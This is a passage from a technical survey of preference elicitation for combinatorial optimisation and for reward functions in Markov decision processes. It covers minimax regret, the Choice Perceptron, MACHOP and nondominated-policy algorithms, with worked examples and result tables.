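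This saves time because the program compares only a few dozen solutions. If the problem with known weights can be solved in polynomial time, even approximately, the whole procedure can also run in polynomial time, with a polynomial number of questions. But the bound on questions is loose. With 20 solutions in each of ten rounds, it allows 4,000 questions, while the knapsack tests with five criteria needed about 13.

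The table compares RIGA with an exact method that finds the best solution at every corner of the feasible set. All figures are averages over 50 runs. Times are for a whole session, and the gap is the percentage by which the recommendation falls short of the simulated person's optimum.

| Problem | Criteria | RIGA: time, questions, gap | Exact method: time, questions, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knapsack, 100 items | 3 | 0.18 s, 10.4, 0.14% | 11.4 s, 8.8, 0.06% |
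| Knapsack, 100 items | 6 | 0.38 s, 14.1, 0.71% | 27.5 s, 25.1, 0.19% |
| Route, 50 cities | 3 | 11.6 s, 14.9, 0.01% | 10.2 s, 7.2, 0.19% |
| Route, 50 cities | 6 | 11.7 s, 24.0, 0.33% | 173.5 s, 23.4, 0.21% |

On the small routing problem, RIGA is no faster and requires twice as many questions. With six criteria, it is 15 times faster on routes and about 70 times faster on knapsacks. It also found routes through 300 cities with six criteria in 185 seconds, using 24 questions, with a gap of 1.1%.

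Unlike the exact method, RIGA does not prove that its recommendation is good. Zero regret within the population shows only that no other member is better, and a solution the algorithm never generated may be better. The exact method guarantees that max regret over all solutions is below the chosen tolerance. Neither method tolerates mistaken answers, because both turn each answer into a strict inequality. The simulated respondents in these tests made no mistakes.

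### Learning from newly built solutions

Constructive preference elicitation drops both the feasible set and the posterior. It keeps a single estimate of the weights and builds new solutions to compare by running a solver on that estimate. Dragone, Teso and Passerini (2017), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation over Hybrid Combinatorial Spaces*, introduced a simple version called the Choice Perceptron. After each comparison, it moves the weights towards the features of the chosen solution and away from those of the rejected one:

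$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,[\phi(y_+) - \phi(y_-)]$$

Here $\phi$ gives a solution's score on each criterion, and $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose the weights are (1, 1), $\eta$ is 0.1 and the person picks $C = (6, 6)$ over $A = (10, 0)$. The difference in scores is (−4, 6), so the new weights are (0.6, 1.6). If this answer was a mistake, later answers can move the weights back.

To generate a question, the solver first finds the best solution under the current weights, then finds a second solution that maximises a mixture of utility and distance from the first. Distance counts fully in the first question, half in the second, a third in the third, and so on, so the program explores early and concentrates on good solutions later.

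Dragone and colleagues prove a bound on the expected loss from the best solution shown in each question, averaged over $T$ questions. They assume that people make mistakes but are at least as likely to choose a better option as a worse one. One term of the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many questions. A second term grows with the share of questions expected to give the program no information, and it doesn't vanish if that share stays constant. The constants also depend on the person's unknown weights, so the program can't use the bound to show the person how good the current recommendation is.

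The solver has to run twice before each question, which can take too long on hard problems. In *Preference Elicitation for Multi-objective Combinatorial Optimization with Active Learning and Maximum Likelihood*, Defresne, Mandi and Guns (2025) avoid this by generating 10,000 random solutions in advance. These can be relaxed solutions, which may break some constraints but still make sense to a person. In their routing problem, a vehicle visits some of the cities and must collect a minimum total prize. A relaxed route is still a proper circuit but may collect less than the minimum.

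The program keeps 25 weight vectors and scores each solution in the pool by its average utility and by how much that utility varies across the vectors. It groups the pool into clusters, picks two clusters at random and shows the highest-scoring solution from each. Without clustering, 98.3% of the pairs in the routing test were near-duplicates, and average regret rose from 0.5% to 13.5%.

They also changed the update by fitting the weights to a Bradley–Terry model. This multiplies each step by the probability that the current weights gave to the opposite answer. In the example above, weights of (1, 1) give a probability of 0.88 that the person will choose $C$. The step is therefore 12% of its original size if the person chooses $C$ and 88% if the person chooses $A$. The program retrains on all the answers after each question.

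The average time to select a question fell sharply:

| Problem | Choice Perceptron | Precomputed pool |
|---|---|---|
| PC configuration | 0.54 s | 0.004 s |
| Route, 10 cities | 0.24 s | 0.001 s |
| Route, 20 cities | 52.2 s | 0.004 s |
| Route, 100 cities | more than 300 s | 0.050 s |

Generating the pool for 100 cities took less than 20 minutes, before the session began. After 100 questions, the new method had an average regret of 2.2% on PC configuration, compared with 6.6% for the Choice Perceptron. On 10-city routes, it had 0.5%, compared with 2.7%. The new method needed 20 questions to get average regret below 10% on these routes, while the Choice Perceptron needed 66. On PC configuration, the two methods needed nearly the same number, 50 and 51.

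All 20 respondents in each test were simulated. The routing test was fairly easy, because the respondents' five true weights came from a distribution that keeps them close to equal, and the program starts from roughly equal weights. The method has no stopping rule, so every session ran for the full 100 questions.

### Explaining logic puzzles

A later application, *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (Foschini, Defresne and colleagues, 2025), involved real people. A program can explain the solution to a Sudoku one cell at a time by showing which filled cells and rules force each value. Each cell has many explanations, and the shortest isn't always the clearest. One with eight filled cells and a single rule can be easier to follow than one with four filled cells and three rules. Foschini and colleagues described each explanation by 12 features, such as the number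 of row rules it uses, and learned how much each feature matters to a person.

The Choice Perceptron often generated pairs in which one explanation was at least as good on every feature, so the answer taught it nothing. Their variant, MACHOP, requires the second explanation to be better on at least one. It also rescales the features, since some counts are much larger than others, and favours differences in features that seem important or that it has rarely tested. The emphasis on feature $i$ is

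$$u_i = q_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\log |Q|}{N_i}}$$

where $|Q|$ is the number of questions so far, $N_i$ is the number in which the feature differed, and $q_i$ is the share of those in which the person chose the explanation that was better on it. After 30 questions, a feature with 15 wins in 20 gets an emphasis of about 1.6. One with a single win in two gets 3.1, so the program tests it more.

Simulated respondents gave a wrong answer 10% of the time, and explanations were scored using the respondents' true weights, with lower scores being better. The Choice Perceptron's Sudoku explanations scored on average 200% higher than the best ones. MACHOP reduced this gap to 40%, and on logic-grid puzzles it reduced the gap from 380% to about 90%. The program took 36 seconds per question for Sudoku and 49 for logic grids. Fixing in advance which fact to explain cut these times to about 12 and 8 seconds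 but made the explanations somewhat worse.

Thirty people then tried both methods on Sudoku, where MACHOP took only 1.4 to 3 seconds per question. At three points they compared the learned explanations with the shortest ones on a new puzzle:

| Questions answered | Chose MACHOP over shortest | Chose Choice Perceptron over shortest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 16% |
| 30 | 71% | 45% |
| 50 | 73% | 39% |

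After ten questions, people still preferred the shortest explanation more often than the learned one, so stopping there would have been worse than using the shortest explanation. Most of the improvement had come by question 30. This is good evidence that the method can learn from real, imperfect answers, although it doesn't show how far the explanations were from each person's favourite.

### Criteria, noise and waiting time

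The exact method seems best when answers are reliable and there are three or four criteria, because it gives a guarantee in a reasonable time. RIGA becomes more attractive with five or six criteria or a harder routing problem, if the person can do without the guarantee. A respondent who often makes mistakes needs one of the other methods. With about five criteria and a few seconds between questions, the posterior gives good recommendations in 15 questions or fewer, and minimax expected regret indicates when to stop.

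Twenty cluster centres probably represent the possible weights much worse with twelve criteria than with five. Constructive elicitation handles twelve criteria better but needs more questions. The pool is the best option when the solver is slow and the person won't wait, because nearly all the computation happens before the session.

The methods can't be ranked by their error figures, because the respondents' preferences differed. Bourdache and colleagues simulated people who care about only one criterion, which makes an initial recommendation based on balanced weights especially bad. The same recommendation would have been close to right for the routing respondents of Defresne and colleagues, who had nearly equal weights.

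### Why the utility stays linear

Solvers for combinatorial problems work best with linear objectives. According to Foschini and colleagues, this is why elicitation for these problems relies on weighted sums, even though methods exist for learning non-linear functions.

The difficulty lies more in the optimisation than in the learning. An ordered weighted average, for instance, sorts a solution's costs and weights them by rank, so the largest cost can count most whichever criterion it belongs to. An answer comparing two given solutions still produces a linear inequality in the weights. But the order of the costs isn't fixed while the solver is searching for a solution, so it needs extra variables and constraints to represent that order.

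A Choquet integral is more general and gives a weight to every subset of criteria, so it can represent criteria that matter more in combination. Six criteria have 64 subsets, but a common simplification gives weights only to single criteria and pairs, for a total of 21.

*RIGA* reports that this flexibility can increase computing time. On routes through 50 cities with three criteria and an exact solver, a session took 66 seconds with a weighted sum, 236 with a Choquet integral and 547 with an ordered weighted average. With five criteria, the weighted sum took 68 seconds, but both non-linear models exceeded the time limit. Replacing the exact solver with a heuristic cut their times to 17 seconds or less, with average gaps below 1%.

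A linear utility can make the best solution impossible to select. Suppose three routes use (0, 10), (10, 0) and (6, 6) units of time and fuel. With weight $w$ on time and $1-w$ on fuel, their weighted totals are $10(1-w)$, $10w$ and 6. One of the first two totals is always 5 or less, so the balanced route never has the lowest total. Someone who wants to avoid using a lot of either time or fuel may still prefer it.

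Methods that tolerate noise make this problem harder to notice. Choosing the balanced route over the first implies that $w$ is at most 0.4, and choosing it over the second implies that $w$ is at least 0.6. A method that enforces both inequalities finds no consistent weights, which reveals that something is wrong. A method that uses a posterior or a perceptron treats the contradiction as noise and recommends a route that the person has just rejected. Asking more questions won't fix this, but testing the learned weights on comparisons kept out of training, as the transplant study did, could expose it.

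A designer who suspects a particular kind of non-linearity can add a criterion that captures it. For example, adding "the larger of the two costs" as a third criterion lets a weighted sum select the balanced route, with weights such as 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The solver then needs only one more variable and two more inequalities. A precomputed pool of solutions also helps, because the program can score them with any function while it asks questions, and only the final search needs a solver. *Noise-Tolerant Active Preference Learning for Multicriteria Choice Problems* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) offers a theoretical guarantee of tolerance to noisy answers for both linear and non-linear functions, but in a combinatorial problem a solver must still optimise the learned function.

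## Eliciting rewards for sequential decisions

The methods in the last section learn weights on a handful of criteria. A Markov decision process can have far more unknowns, because each action in each state may have its own reward. A program can learn from records how often an action leads to a given state, but it can't observe rewards, which depend on what a particular person wants. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, treated finding these rewards as a preference elicitation problem and extended minimax regret from products to policies. With their method, a person has to state far fewer rewards, and can state them far less precisely. They also point out that people tend to judge a state by what it leads to as well as by its immediate reward, a difficulty their method doesn't help with.

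### A policy as a list of frequencies

Suppose someone who lives in a city decides each year whether to stay or move to the coast. A year in the city is worth $x$, a year on the coast is worth $y$, and a year spent moving is worth 0. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, next year counts for 90% as much as this one, the year after for 81%, and so on. Staying in the city forever is then worth $x(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots) = 10x$, and moving at once and staying on the coast is worth $9y$.

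The 10 and the 9 are occupancy frequencies. The occupancy frequency $f(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later times discounted:

| Policy | Stay in city | Move to coast | Stay on coast | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the city | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10x |
| Move at once | 0 | 1 | 9 | 9y |

A policy's value is the sum of each reward times its frequency:

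$$V = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\, f(s,a) = r \cdot f$$

A policy's expected value is linear in the rewards, with each reward weighted by how often the policy earns it, even if the process is random and never ends. These frequencies depend only on the policy and the transition probabilities, so the program can compute them without information about the person's preferences.

Only some lists of frequencies are possible. The total frequency of each state must equal the probability $\alpha(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from other states and from itself:

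$$\sum_a f(s,a) = \alpha(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, f(s',a')$$

For the coast, the flow is 0.9 × 1 from moving there plus 0.9 × 9 from staying, which gives 9 as required. These equations are linear, so a single linear program (LP) can optimize over all policies at once. For 1,000 states and ten actions, the LP has 10,000 variables and 1,000 equations, even though there are $10^{1000}$ policies.

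The average of two valid lists is also valid and describes a policy that makes some choices at random. Averaging the two rows above gives frequencies of 5, 0.5 and 4.5. To recover the policy, the program divides each frequency by the total for its state. In the city that total is 5.5, so the person moves with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 each year.

### Minimax regret over policies

Minimax regret has the same form as before, with frequencies in place of products. If $R$ is the feasible set of reward functions, $f$ the chosen policy and $g$ the rival,

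$$MMR(R) = \min_f \; \max_{r \in R} \; \max_g \; \big[r \cdot g - r \cdot f\big]$$

Suppose the program knows only that $x$ is between 3 and 6 and $y$ is between 0 and 10. Someone who stays in the city could lose 90 − 30 = 60, and someone who moves at once could lose 60 − 0 = 60. The random policy loses half the difference between the two, whichever turns out to be better, so its max regret is 30 and it is the minimax choice. Because this regret is an average over the random choices, the policy is reasonable for a computer system that makes the same kind of decision thousands of times, but less so for somebody choosing where to live.

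Most earlier work on MDPs with uncertain parameters maximised worst-case value instead, which is easier to compute because the calculation can proceed one time step at a time. If each reward has its own bounds, a policy's value is lowest when every reward is at its lower bound at every step. Regret has no such fixed worst case, because a high reward increases regret when the rival policy collects it and reduces regret when the chosen policy does.

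Treating each step separately would therefore exaggerate regret. Suppose a policy and its rival both collect the same unknown reward once, but the rival collects it one step earlier. If the reward is between 0 and 10, the delay reduces the policy's return by at most 1. A step-by-step calculation could set the reward to 10 when the rival collects it and to 0 one step later, giving a regret of 10, which no single reward function produces.

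The program has to consider all the steps together, which it does with a master LP:

$$\min_{f,\,\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_i \cdot g_i - r_i \cdot f \le \delta \;\; \text{for each } i \text{ on the list}$$

The flow equations for $f$ also apply. Each entry on the list is a feasible reward function $r_i$ with its best policy $g_i$. A complete list would need an entry for every corner of the feasible set, and separate bounds on 50 rewards give $2^{50}$ corners, about a quadrillion. The program instead uses constraint generation, as with products. The master LP is fast to solve because it is the standard LP for an MDP with one extra inequality per entry.

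### Finding the worst reward function

At each round the program has to find the reward function and rival policy that give the current policy its largest regret. This is difficult because the term $r \cdot g$ multiplies unknown rewards by unknown frequencies. For products, one factor in each multiplication was 0 or 1, so the program could replace the result with a new variable and two inequalities. That replacement doesn't work here because frequencies can take any value in a range.

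Regan and Boutilier describe the rival by its values instead. $V(s)$ is the total discounted reward it collects from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is the total if it takes action $a$ first. A 0-1 variable $I(s,a)$ equals 1 if the rival takes action $a$ in state $s$. The MIP maximises $\sum_s \alpha(s)V(s) - r \cdot f$ over all feasible $r$, subject to

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

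$$V(s) \ge Q(s,a), \qquad V(s) \le Q(s,a) + \big(1 - I(s,a)\big)\,M(s,a), \qquad \sum_a I(s,a) = 1$$

For the action that the rival takes, $I = 1$ and the $M$ term disappears, so the two inequalities force $V(s)$ to equal $Q(s,a)$. For every other action, $I = 0$, and $M$ is so large that the upper limit has no effect. Without this big-M constraint, nothing would limit $V$ from above, and the solver could increase the regret indefinitely.

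As with the upper limit $\bar{u}$ in product configuration, a smaller $M$ gives a tighter relaxation and usually a faster search. To choose $M$, Regan and Boutilier take the highest value obtainable from the state when every reward is at its upper bound and subtract the value of the action when every reward is at its lower bound. For staying in the city, this gives 90 − 30 = 60.

The MIP needs one 0-1 variable for every state-action pair, which means 50 for ten states and five actions, and 900 for 90 states and ten actions. In tests on random MDPs, solving time grew faster than linearly with the number of states, and Regan and Boutilier concluded that exact minimax regret was practical only for small problems. Nearly all the time went into solving this MIP, since the loop needed few rounds. As with products, most of the gap between the master LP's regret and the current policy's true max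 regret closed early.

Zhang and Parkes (2008) give solving times in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* for a related MIP, which uses the same kind of big-M constraints to choose incentives that lead someone else to adopt a useful policy. With five actions, the solver took about 20 seconds for 16 states and four to seven minutes for 20 states, at least 12 times as long. Their MIP is more complicated than the one for max regret because it tracks the values of both parties and the cost of the incentives, but both search a set of policies that grows exponentially with the number of states. In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier call regret computation theoretically intractable and speed it up by considering only policies that could be optimal.

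### Dropping the whole-number requirement

The LP relaxation lets each $I(s,a)$ be a fraction, as if the rival could partly take several actions at once. With five actions at 0.2 each, $V(s)$ can be up to $0.8M$ above each $Q(s,a)$. The relaxed values can therefore be much higher than any real policy could achieve.

The reward function in the relaxed solution is still feasible, because the relaxation keeps every constraint from the person's answers. The program discards the relaxed values, solves an ordinary MDP to find the best policy for this reward function, and calculates the regret against that policy. A person with these rewards would lose that amount, but another feasible reward function might give a larger loss, so the figure is a lower bound on max regret.

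Constraint generation is then no longer guaranteed to converge to the exact answer, because it can stop when the relaxation fails to find a worse reward function that does exist. The master LP still gives a lower bound on minimax regret, since every entry on its list is possible. But a user who wants a guarantee needs an upper bound. If the computed regret is 2, the real worst case could be 2 or 20. The relaxed MIP's own objective is an upper bound, but the fractions of $M$ probably make it too loose to be useful.

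In practice the lower bound was close. Over 100 runs on random MDPs, the average relative error in minimax regret was well under 10%, and the error in max regret did not grow with the number of states. These tests could only include MDPs small enough to solve exactly, so they don't establish the error on large ones. Regan and Boutilier also tried alternating between finding the best rival for a fixed reward function and finding the worst reward function for a fixed rival. This requires solving only LPs, but it worked no better than the simpler relaxation.

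### Which reward to ask about

As with products, the program asks whether a reward is above the midpoint of its current interval, and one rule picks the reward with the widest interval. The other rule, current solution, now uses occupancy frequencies to judge how much each reward matters. If $\Delta(s,a)$ is the width of the interval, the program picks the pair with the highest

$$\max\{f(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a),\; g(s,a)\,\Delta(s,a)\}$$

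where $f$ is the recommended policy and $g$ is its worst rival. Frequency times width is the most that this uncertainty can change the policy's value. A reward with an interval of width 50 but a frequency of 0.01 can change it by at most 0.5. The coast reward has an interval of width 10 and a frequency of 9 under the policy of moving at once, so it can change that policy's value by 90.

In the example, the program's query is whether a year on the coast is worth at least 5. Either answer reduces minimax regret from 30 to 12.

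A program that uses the widest-interval rule needs regret only to decide when to stop, so it can reduce waiting by computing regret less often, for example after every ten questions. The current-solution rule needs a recommended policy and a rival policy before each question, but an approximate solution is enough, so the rule works with the relaxation.

### Random problems and shared servers

Regan and Boutilier first tested the rules on 20 random MDPs with ten states and five actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. A simulated respondent answered every question correctly. With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the program found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. Max regret reached zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or less than two per reward. Narrowing all 50 reward intervals to about 1% of their width would have taken 350 questions.

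Under the current-solution rule, most of the rewards remained uncertain at the end, with the intervals keeping 67.8% of their original total length. The widest-interval rule left 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly. Across the 20 MDPs, the current-solution rule selected no questions about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs and up to eight about each of a few important ones. Each question halves an interval, so eight reduce it to 1/256 of its original width.

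They also ran both query rules with policies chosen for their worst-case value. Those policies needed only two LPs, so they were much quicker to compute, but they had far higher regret. After the first few questions, the minimax regret program with the current-solution rule even achieved better worst-case values than the programs designed to maximise them. Its questions removed uncertainty where it affected the policy most.

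The second test used a computing system in which two servers share three units of resource. Each server has three levels of demand, which gives nine combinations, and there are ten ways to allocate the resource, so the MDP has 90 states. The ten actions are the possible new allocations. The reward is the total utility of the servers' current resources, minus a penalty for taking resources away.

| | Random MDPs | Shared servers |
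|---|---|---|
| States and actions | 10 and 5 | 90 and 10 |
| State-action pairs | 50 | 900 |
| Regret computation | Exact MIP | LP relaxation, under 3 s each |
| Questions | Under 100 for zero max regret | About 200 for almost zero |
| Questions per pair | Under 2 | Under 0.25 |

In the server problem, the program's queries covered an average of 106.5 different pairs, or 12% of the total. Queries from the current-solution rule with worst-case value covered 68%.

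The respondents in this application would be programs, because each server has to run a demanding optimisation and simulation to answer one question. That justifies using a lot of computation to ask fewer questions, and it is more reasonable to assume exact answers from a program than from a person.

The server problem also has structure that would reduce the number of unknowns, because each server's utility depends only on its own demand and resources. With three demand levels and zero to three units of resource, there are 12 numbers per server and 24 for both, plus the costs of moving resources. Regan and Boutilier's *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes* develops query rules and regret algorithms for additive rewards like these and tests them on computing resources and assistive technology.

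### Finding a good policy and proving it

A program can recommend the right policy long before it can show that the policy is right. Suppose the true value of a year is 4 in the city and 6 on the coast, so that moving at once is worth 54 and staying is worth 40. Once the person says that a year on the coast is worth at least 5, moving could lose at most 15, while staying could lose 60. A program choosing between these two fixed policies will already recommend moving, which is correct.

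The program can't infer this yet, because a year in the city could still be worth 6. Its next question is whether a year there is worth at least 4.5, and the person says no. The recommendation is still to move, but its max regret is now zero, because moving is worth at least 45 and staying, the only rival option, is worth at most 45.

In the random MDPs, proving that a policy was near-optimal took roughly as many questions as finding it. Regan and Boutilier could tell when the policy became nearly optimal because they knew the simulated respondent's rewards. With a real user, only max regret is available, and it is still high at that point. If the user doesn't need a guarantee, the designer could fix the number of questions in advance, but couldn't tell from the session whether that number was enough.

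The proof also requires computing the regret exactly. In the server problem, the regret reported after 200 questions was almost zero, but this was only a lower bound because it came from the relaxation. The policy's true loss under the simulated rewards was also almost zero, which is good evidence that the recommendation was sound. But a real user would have neither an upper bound nor the true rewards to check it against.

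### Immediate reward and long-term value

These results depend on every answer being correct, and Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to later work. Even a careful person may answer wrongly, because it is hard to judge an immediate reward without thinking about what comes next. Someone may rate a dull job highly because it leads to a better one. The MDP already includes a separate reward for the better job, so that job's value is counted twice.

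*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) compares two explanations of how people choose between short segments of behaviour. The usual one assumes that people add up the rewards within each segment. The other uses each segment's regret, which also takes into account how good the starting and final states are. In one of the paper's illustrations, a car is speeding towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another has just escaped a crash with a scrape. The first car has lost no reward so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Regret predicted people's real choices in a grid-world driving task better than summed reward did.

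A small amount of this confusion can ruin a policy. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) prove this in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* with a three-state MDP, which can be illustrated with a holiday. An ordinary day is worth 0, a day of packing is worth −1, and a day on holiday is worth 20. A person who packs can go on holiday the next day, and then has to wait an average of 100 ordinary days before packing again. Going on holiday whenever possible gives 19 points every 102 days on average, or about 0.19 a day.

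Now suppose the person says that a day of packing is worth 1, because it means the holiday is near. Under these rewards, the best policy appears to be packing every day and never leaving, which is worth 1 a day, while taking holidays is worth 21/102, or about 0.21. Packing forever really gives −1 a day, the worst possible result. Minimax regret doesn't reveal the problem, since it would be zero for this policy under the stated rewards.

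The error is severe here because the person can pack every day but can rarely go on the holiday. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and the states that lead to them are easy to stay in. In other environments, some extra reward for useful steps may do little harm.

Clearer instructions help only partly. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people judge segments by one of two rules, summed reward or regret. Showing people the calculated amounts worked well, but this is impossible when the rewards are unknown. Training worked on the task that people trained on, but for one of the rules it failed on a new task, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some rules in some settings.

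A more direct solution is to ask about the long-term result. Regan and Boutilier suggest comparing whole policies, which separates reward from value but demands a lot of the person. The person could instead compare complete sequences of events, though these contain irrelevant detail. Regan and Boutilier thought short summaries might be easier to compare, such as how many times each important event would happen. If rewards are a weighted sum of these counts, each comparison still gives a linear inequality, so the regret computation needs little change.

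The heart-transplant study did something similar by asking people to compare yearly totals and averages for the whole system. Zilberstein and colleagues argue that the more common question, which of two patients should get a heart, confuses means with ends, because a person has to guess how a priority rule would affect survival and fairness over many years. An optimiser can predict those effects much better, so the person only needs to judge the results. Comparing system-wide outcomes also reduced the problem to six weights, however many patients and hearts the policy had to handle.

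*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) extends the use of event summaries to made-up ones. Language models propose a small set of features and a likely range for the total of each one. For a pandemic policy, the features might include the number of critical cases and the severity of the lockdown. The program draws random totals from these ranges and presents pairs that differ in at most two features for comparison. For noiseless answers, it solves two LPs for each candidate pair to find the largest and smallest values of $w \cdot (\Phi_1 - \Phi_2)$ over the feasible weights $w$, where $\Phi_1$ and $\Phi_2$ are the two lists of totals. If these values have opposite signs, different feasible weights rank the pair differently, and the gap between the values measures the size of the disagreement. The program presents the pair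 with the largest such gap.

The program doesn't need to run a policy or a simulator to create its questions. In tests on pandemic rules, insulin doses and highway driving, the learned rewards ranked real trajectories more accurately than those a language model wrote directly. However, simulated respondents or language models answered all the questions, and many of the invented totals may be physically impossible. The method also gives no bound on the regret of the resulting policy.

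Zhang and Parkes observe behaviour instead of asking questions. Their program guesses a reward function that would explain a person's current policy, then offers incentives that should change the policy if the guess is right. If the person does something else, the guess was wrong, and the new policy adds linear inequalities that narrow the set of possible reward functions. People don't have to separate reward from value, because the inequalities assume that they plan ahead. In simulations of a child walking home from school, with up to 16 states, the best version needed fewer than seven rounds on average. But the simulations assumed that the child planned perfectly and that its parents could observe what it would do in every state.

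## Narrowing the search to policies that could be optimal

Exact minimax regret was practical only for small MDPs because it needed a slow MIP to find the worst reward function and the rival policy that goes with it. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, cite a 2009 proof by Xu and Mannor that computing the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard when rewards are uncertain. But the MIP searches all policies, including many that aren't optimal for any reward function consistent with the answers so far, and Regan and Boutilier exclude those from the search.

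A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one feasible reward function. In the earlier example, a person chooses between the city, where a year is worth $x$ (between 3 and 6), and the coast, where a year is worth $y$ (between 0 and 10). Staying in the city is worth $10x$ and moving at once is worth $9y$. Suppose a third policy splits every year between two homes, for a discounted total of 6 years in the city, 3 on the coast and 1 on the road. It is worth $6x + 3y$, which beats staying only if $y$ is above $4x/3$ and beats moving only if $y$ is below $x$. These conditions can't both hold, so splitting the year is dominated, even though someone who loves the coast would rank it second.

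To compute a policy's maximum regret, we need to consider only nondominated rivals. The regret of policy $f$ against rival $g$ under a feasible reward function $r$ is $r \cdot g - r \cdot f$. The second term doesn't depend on $g$, so for any fixed $r$, regret is largest when $g$ is the best policy for $r$. That policy is nondominated by definition. This holds for every feasible $r$, including the one that maximizes regret.

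### One small LP per policy

When the rival $g$ comes from a list, its frequencies are no longer unknown, so an LP can replace the MIP and find the reward function that favours $g$ most over $f$:

$$\max_{r \in R} \; r \cdot g - r \cdot f$$

The program solves this LP for each nondominated policy and keeps the largest result. In the example, the random policy halfway between staying and moving is worth $5x + 4.5y$. Against staying, the LP maximises $5x - 4.5y$ and gets 30, at $x = 6$ and $y = 0$. Against moving, it maximises $4.5y - 5x$ and also gets 30, at $x = 3$ and $y = 10$. The max regret is 30, as before, and the program doesn't need to check splitting the year. The rest of the constraint generation loop stays the same.

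On random MDPs with three to seven states and five actions, this took roughly a tenth of the MIP's time. Xu and Mannor had proposed a single large LP that includes every nondominated policy, but solving it took more than 100 seconds when there were over 1,000 such policies. These times cover computing regret but not generating the list of nondominated policies, which is harder.

### Building the list

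Regan and Boutilier's algorithm for this, πWitness, adapts an older method for planning when the current state is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Pick any feasible reward function and put its best policy on the list.
2. Take a policy from the list and change one decision: if the process starts in state $s$, take action $a$ first, then follow the policy as usual.
3. Use an LP to look for a feasible reward function under which the changed policy beats every policy on the list.
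4. If there is one, solve the ordinary MDP for that reward function, add its best policy to the list, and repeat step 3.
5. Stop when no change to any policy on the list leads to a new one.

If $f^{s:a}$ denotes the frequencies of the changed policy, the LP in step 3 is

$$\max_{r \in R,\,\delta} \; \delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad \delta \le f^{s:a} \cdot r - f' \cdot r \;\; \text{for each } f' \text{ on the list}$$

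A positive $\delta$ means the search has succeeded. Suppose the list contains only staying in the city. Changing the first decision to moving gives an LP that maximises $9y - 10x$, with a maximum of 60 at $x = 3$ and $y = 10$. Moving is the best policy for those rewards, so it joins the list. The program also tries splitting the first year and staying in the city afterwards, which is worth $9.6x + 0.3y$. This beats staying only if $y$ is above $4x/3$, and in that case moving is better than both. The other changes fail too, so the program stops with two policies.

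The algorithm can't stop too early. Suppose a policy missing from the list is better than every policy on it under some feasible $r$. Then the best policy on the list under $r$ isn't optimal, and by a standard result about MDPs, at least one of its decisions can be changed to improve it. The changed policy is better under $r$ than every policy on the list, so step 3 would have found it.

With $|\Gamma|$ nondominated policies, the program tests at most $|\Gamma||S||A|$ changes, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. Each LP has at most one inequality per policy on the list, plus those from the person's answers. The total time is polynomial in the size of the MDP and the length of the list. This is consistent with the NP-hardness result because the list can contain as many as $|A|^{|S|}$ policies. Even with 6,116 policies, 64 states and five actions, the program would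 have to test up to about two million changes.

### Why reward dimension matters most

Regan and Boutilier tested πWitness on MDPs whose states are combinations of yes-or-no attributes. The reward was a sum of separate terms for a few of these attributes. They first kept two attributes in the reward and increased the number of states, running 20 random MDPs of each size:

| States | Mean number of nondominated policies | Mean time |
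|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.5 | 0.06 s |
| 8 | 3.8 | 0.15 s |
| 16 | 7.2 | 0.43 s |
| 32 | 8.0 | 1.2 s |
| 64 | 11.3 | 4.9 s |

Then they kept 64 states and increased the reward dimension, which is the number of independent unknown numbers in the reward function:

| Reward dimension | Mean number of nondominated policies | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 | 1.1 s |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 s |
| 6 | 760 | 1,178 s |
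| 8 | 6,116 | 80,642 s |

The last running time is more than 22 hours, and its standard deviation across runs was almost as large as the mean. "Dimension" means different things in the two tests. Regan and Boutilier call the reward in the first test two-dimensional because it depends on two attributes, but the reward in the second test has two dimensions per attribute, one for each value. The first test therefore corresponds to dimension 4 in the second, and its 64-state results roughly match that row.

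An MDP with ten separate yes-or-no decisions shows why dimension matters so much. If each decision has its own unknown reward, which could be positive or negative, any combination of decisions could be best, so there are 1,024 nondominated policies. If each decision instead trades money for time at a different rate, the only unknown is how much the person values time. As that value rises, the decisions switch from money to time one by one, and each switches only once. At most 11 policies can then be optimal, although the MDP has the same number of states and actions.

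Most of the policies that extra states add are worse than an existing policy whatever the rewards are, but with more unknown rewards, more policies could be optimal. With a single attribute, the best policy depends only on which of its two values the person prefers, so about two policies are enough. The method therefore scales to large MDPs only if a few numbers determine the reward. With five actions and a separate reward for each action in each of 64 states, the reward would have 320 dimensions.

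*A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs* (Oh and Kim, 2012) gives a faster way to build the list. Each nondominated policy is optimal for some region of reward functions, and together these regions cover the whole feasible set. The algorithm starts in one region, crosses each border, and finds the best policy on the other side. The LP for crossing a border doesn't grow with the list, so the total time is proportional to the number of policies on the list. This was typically orders of magnitude faster than πWitness, though building the list still took most of the time and computing regret took little.

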